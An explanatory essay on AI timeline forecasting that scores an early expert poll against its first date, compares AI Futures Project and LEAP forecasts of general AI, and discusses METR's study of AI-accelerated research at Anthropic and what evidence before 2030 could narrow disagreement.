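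Research on energy costs suggests that experts may have useful knowledge but be bad at turning it into forecasts. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Meng and colleagues found in 2021 that models predicted the costs of energy technologies better than experts did. The models used experience curves, which assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic.

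In 2024 another group asked experts to rate features of the technologies instead, such as how complex the designs were and how much each installation needed customising. The group converted those ratings into cost ranges, which overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100% for the three technologies it checked. A similar survey in AI might ask which kinds of work lack training data or quick feedback, and use a model to estimate the dates. But nobody has a unit for progress towards general AI that is as easy to count as production.

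### A poll whose first date has passed

One of the earliest AI polls to ask for probabilities has reached the first of its dates. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when HLMI would exist, meaning machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The groups were people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. About 31% replied, which made 170 responses. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives the median answers:

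| Chance that HLMI exists | Median year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 |
| 50% | 2040 |
| 90% | 2075 |

(The medians leave out people who answered "never". There were 28 of them at the 90% level, so including them would make the last date later.)

The poll implied a 90% chance that HLMI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2022, and it didn't. This result is stronger evidence against forecasts that gave HLMI a higher chance of arriving by then. It favors the poll over a forecast of even odds by 1.8 to one. It also favors a forecast that HLMI certainly wouldn't arrive over the poll, but only by 1.1 to one. The number of respondents doesn't make this test any stronger, because all 170 were forecasting the same event.

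If 2022 passed without the milestone and there were no other news, the date by which the poll gives even odds would move from 2040 to about 2044, assuming a straight line between the poll's last two points.

Forecasts of a very long wait are even harder to test this way. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Until 2056, the absence of such a machine is equally consistent with both answers, and only its arrival could prove them wrong.

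### Dates for general AI today

Current forecasts range from next year to the middle of the century, but they aren't all for the same milestone. The table compares forecasts by AI Futures Project authors with those by respondents to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

| Forecasters | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
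| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |

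The LEAP dates are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which most of the panel would agree that general AI exists, on the condition that this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Multiplying through, a 50% chance by 2050 becomes 40%, and the date with even odds overall moves to about 2057. (A footnote in the institute's post adds to the confusion by describing the standard as beating the top human, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile.)

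The second and third rows describe nearly the same ability, so they best show how much of the disagreement comes from definitions. The AI Futures version demands more skill, while the LEAP version also requires a company to sell the system at a reasonable cost and a majority of the panel to agree that it qualifies. Yet AI Futures gives its version a 35% to 65% chance of being met before 2028, and LEAP's figures imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. Delays in selling the system or getting the panel's agreement could explain a difference of a few years, but hardly one this large.

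Part of the gap is due to timing. LEAP's panellists answered about six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which AI Futures says influenced its forecasts more than any other single source. AI Futures' date for AI researchers also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, whereas LEAP's dates allow for a slowdown.

The first row concerns only one occupation, and how much this matters depends on how quickly a person expects AI to go from automating that occupation to automating others. AI Futures predicts that automated researchers would quickly build AI that can do other white-collar work, perhaps within months. LEAP's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, but doesn't expect general AI until 20 years after that. Someone with that view could accept an early date for automated AI research and still expect other work to take much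 longer to automate.

Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will keep speeding up its own development. If general AI is 20 years away at the old pace, a constant 1.7-fold speed-up shortens the wait to about 12 years. If the speed-up starts at 1.7 and grows by a factor of 1.7 each year, the wait is less than four years. Two people who agree on how much AI is helping today can therefore differ by about eight years on when general AI will arrive.

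The AI Futures Project's revisions show the effect on a smaller scale. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the date for full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would help less with research before that point.

METR looked for obstacles that might stop the acceleration at Anthropic. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of a major one in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic's researchers still mostly use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI working on its own would soon contribute more.

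### What could separate the views before 2030

It is hard to find an event that would change people's minds. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and that they expected to shift their beliefs the most. To move a consistent sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few events in the next four years could be that decisive.

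The gap over dates is smaller, and repeated measurements of how fast models are improving should do the most to narrow it. By the end of 2027, Anthropic's rate of progress should be well above twice the old rate if AI's help is compounding, and near or below that if the acceleration was a single step. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but outsiders would have more reason to trust a series of measurements by a group like METR, especially if Anthropic redacted less.

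Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect general AI late should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, or does more than half of AI research. Success on the eight-hour software tasks in LEAP's survey would be less informative, because experts who expect general AI in 2050 already expect AI to manage those tasks by 2030.

The AI Futures forecast for 2027 will be the first to reach its date. If "likely" means 60% and a sceptic gives 5%, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher that year would favour the forecast by 12 to one, while its absence would favour the sceptic by about 2.4 to one. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether one has arrived, because the definition depends on what a company would choose if it had to, and no company is likely to face that choice. A rough substitute would be to check whether the leading companies are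 still competing to hire human researchers in 2028.

If automated researchers arrive, the next few years will test the other half of the disagreement. AI Futures predicts that AI would take over the rest of white-collar work soon after. If lawyers, accountants and managers were still outperforming AI in 2030, that would be good evidence for a long wait between automating AI research and automating everything else.
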